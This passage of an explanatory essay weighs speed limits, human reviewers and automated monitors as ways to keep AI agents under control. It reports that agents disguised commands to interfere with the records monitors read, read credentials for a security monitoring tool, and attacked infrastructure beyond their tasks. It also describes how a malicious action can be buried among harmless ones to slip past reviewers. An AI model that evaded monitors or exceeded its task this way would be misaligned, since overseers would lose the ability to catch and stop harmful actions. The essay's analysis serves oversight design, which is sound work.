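In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, so it is not evidence of how quickly real people tire. The actions are one small set, and Turan alone labelled them. A related test of how much reviewers agree about risk used AI models playing three different personalities as the reviewers.

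The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. Its fatigue depends only on the number of reviews, so a speed limit that spread the same reviews over a longer period would make no difference. Real people recover when they rest, so the slower pace might help them, though long gaps between requests could bring back the vigilance problem.

A cumulative limit on requests would work even in the model, because a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews stays fully reliable if they never receive more than 25. The agent would have to stop when it reached the limit. If it could continue without approval, it would lose supervision just when it was making the most requests.

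Such a limit would also make it harder to hide a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the program sent 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. When the program sent 26%, the malicious action never got through with fewer than about 100 harmless ones.

### Automated monitors

An automated monitor doesn't get tired and can assess an action in seconds, so it shortens the response time and allows the agent to run faster. The refund company's staff needed 45 minutes to stop a faulty agent, so the company could allow 2 refunds at once and 0.4 a minute after that. With a monitor that stops a faulty agent within one minute, the company could raise the rate to 18 refunds a minute for the same maximum loss of $1,000.

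When the monitor misses a fault, the staff still need 45 minutes, and in that time the agent can now issue 812 refunds, for a loss of $40,600. If the monitor misses one fault in ten, the average loss per fault could be almost $5,000, about five times the maximum loss under the old limit. The company is now less safe than it was without the monitor, because speeding up the agent added more risk than the monitor removed.

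A second limit, based on the staff's response time, fixes most of this. If the company can tolerate a rare loss of $5,000, it can allow bursts of 18 refunds a minute but no more than 100 refunds in any 45 minutes. On a normal day the agent would never reach the second limit.

Monitors still miss many dangerous actions. STEPSAFE, a monitor built by Gu and colleagues, reads an agent's task and recent history before each action, then lets the agent continue, asks a question or stops it. It scored 53 across five sets of tests, the highest of the open-source monitors they compared. The score is the percentage of dangerous cases a monitor catches minus the percentage of safe ones it wrongly flags. For example, a monitor that caught 73% of dangerous cases and flagged 20% of safe ones would score 53, but it would miss more than a quarter of the dangerous cases and often interrupt ordinary work.

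OpenAI uses monitors and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have reversed the decision of 27 June, because staff who aren't sure have to pause. If the whole response takes an hour, an owner who can tolerate 1,000 actions can allow 1,000 an hour. If it takes 205 hours, as it did in July, the same owner can allow only about five an hour.

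OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company tested the monitor on an incident it already understood, and METR's review did not cover OpenAI's proposed fixes.

Agents can also interfere with what a monitor reads. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some commands as others, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, agents tried to interfere, and the secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

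A simple counter is harder to evade by disguising commands, since a disguised command still counts as one command. A counter that weights each action lacks this advantage, because it would count a deletion disguised as a file read at the lower weight of a read.

### Cyber defence and competition

Speed limits are a poor fit for agents that defend computers against attack. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately and argues that organisations will need more AI in their defences. During OpenAI's own clean-up, in the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down 6 programs that agents had created, disabled 311 stores of messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. A defensive agent limited to one action a minute would have needed more than five and a half hours for those 339 steps.

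Engineers usually exempt a short list of protective actions from speed limits, such as reactor trips and emergency braking. Under a similar exemption, a defensive agent could disconnect machines and suspend accounts at full speed, because people can reverse both, but it would have to wait before deleting anything. However, after a false alarm, the agent might disconnect every computer in a hospital within a minute, and reconnecting them an hour later may be too late for some patients. The exempt actions therefore need a limit too, set high enough to respond to a real attack and lower where a disconnection could hurt someone.

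Competition is probably a more common objection. The developers in *The Perils of Agency* were reluctant to adopt safeguards that reduced a product's value or conflicted with its schedule. Many of their safeguards restricted the autonomy that made an agent useful. The developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether a safeguard worked, so they could see its drawbacks more easily than its benefits.

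Whether the delay is worth its cost depends heavily on how often faults happen. Suppose the refund company has a monitor and is deciding whether to also keep the slow limit, which was based on its staff's response time. The limit would save $39,600 each time the monitor missed a fault, but would cost $50 a day in lost business. It is worth keeping if the monitor misses a fault once a year, which makes the average saving about $108 a day, but not if the monitor misses one every ten years, which makes it about $11 a day. A company with a new agent can't tell from experience which of these cases it is in.

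A speed limit is much less of a disadvantage if it covers only risky actions. An agent that can read, calculate and draft at full speed loses little by waiting before it deletes or publishes something. A law that imposed the same limit on all competitors would remove most of the remaining disadvantage, at least in countries that enforced it.

### What regulators and researchers recommend

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a requirement. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article doesn't specify a response time or a maximum speed, but it could lead to speed limits indirectly, because a provider whose agent could do damage before anyone reached the button would have trouble showing that the oversight was effective.

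Most of the EU AI Act's duties may not apply to many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that these duties cover only high-risk systems, and that an agent does not necessarily count as one. The EU has also delayed them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

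Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. They reviewed work available by the end of August 2026 and found that the evidence that agents can take more kinds of action was stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify those actions or recover from mistakes. They mention rate and cost limits only as one part of the software around an agent, alongside approvals, monitoring and recovery procedures. They advise expanding what an agent may do only where there is evidence that, among other things, failures can be detected and recovery is safe. An operator could treat speed the same way, starting with a low limit and raising it only after timing how quickly staff respond in unannounced drills.

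The organisations involved in the July incidents are concentrating on measures other than speed limits. OpenAI is restricting its agents' network access, expanding its monitoring, and building tools to stop tests quickly. AISI plans tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

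These priorities seem reasonable. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. If harm fell in proportion to speed, a rate limit would have to slow the agents by more than a hundredfold to match that.

No one yet knows whether harm falls in proportion to speed. A controlled test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without a rate limit, then compare the harm done and the useful work completed. None of the studies or incident reports above describes such a test, so every figure for what a limit would have prevented at Hugging Face or AISI is a calculation from the published times and counts.
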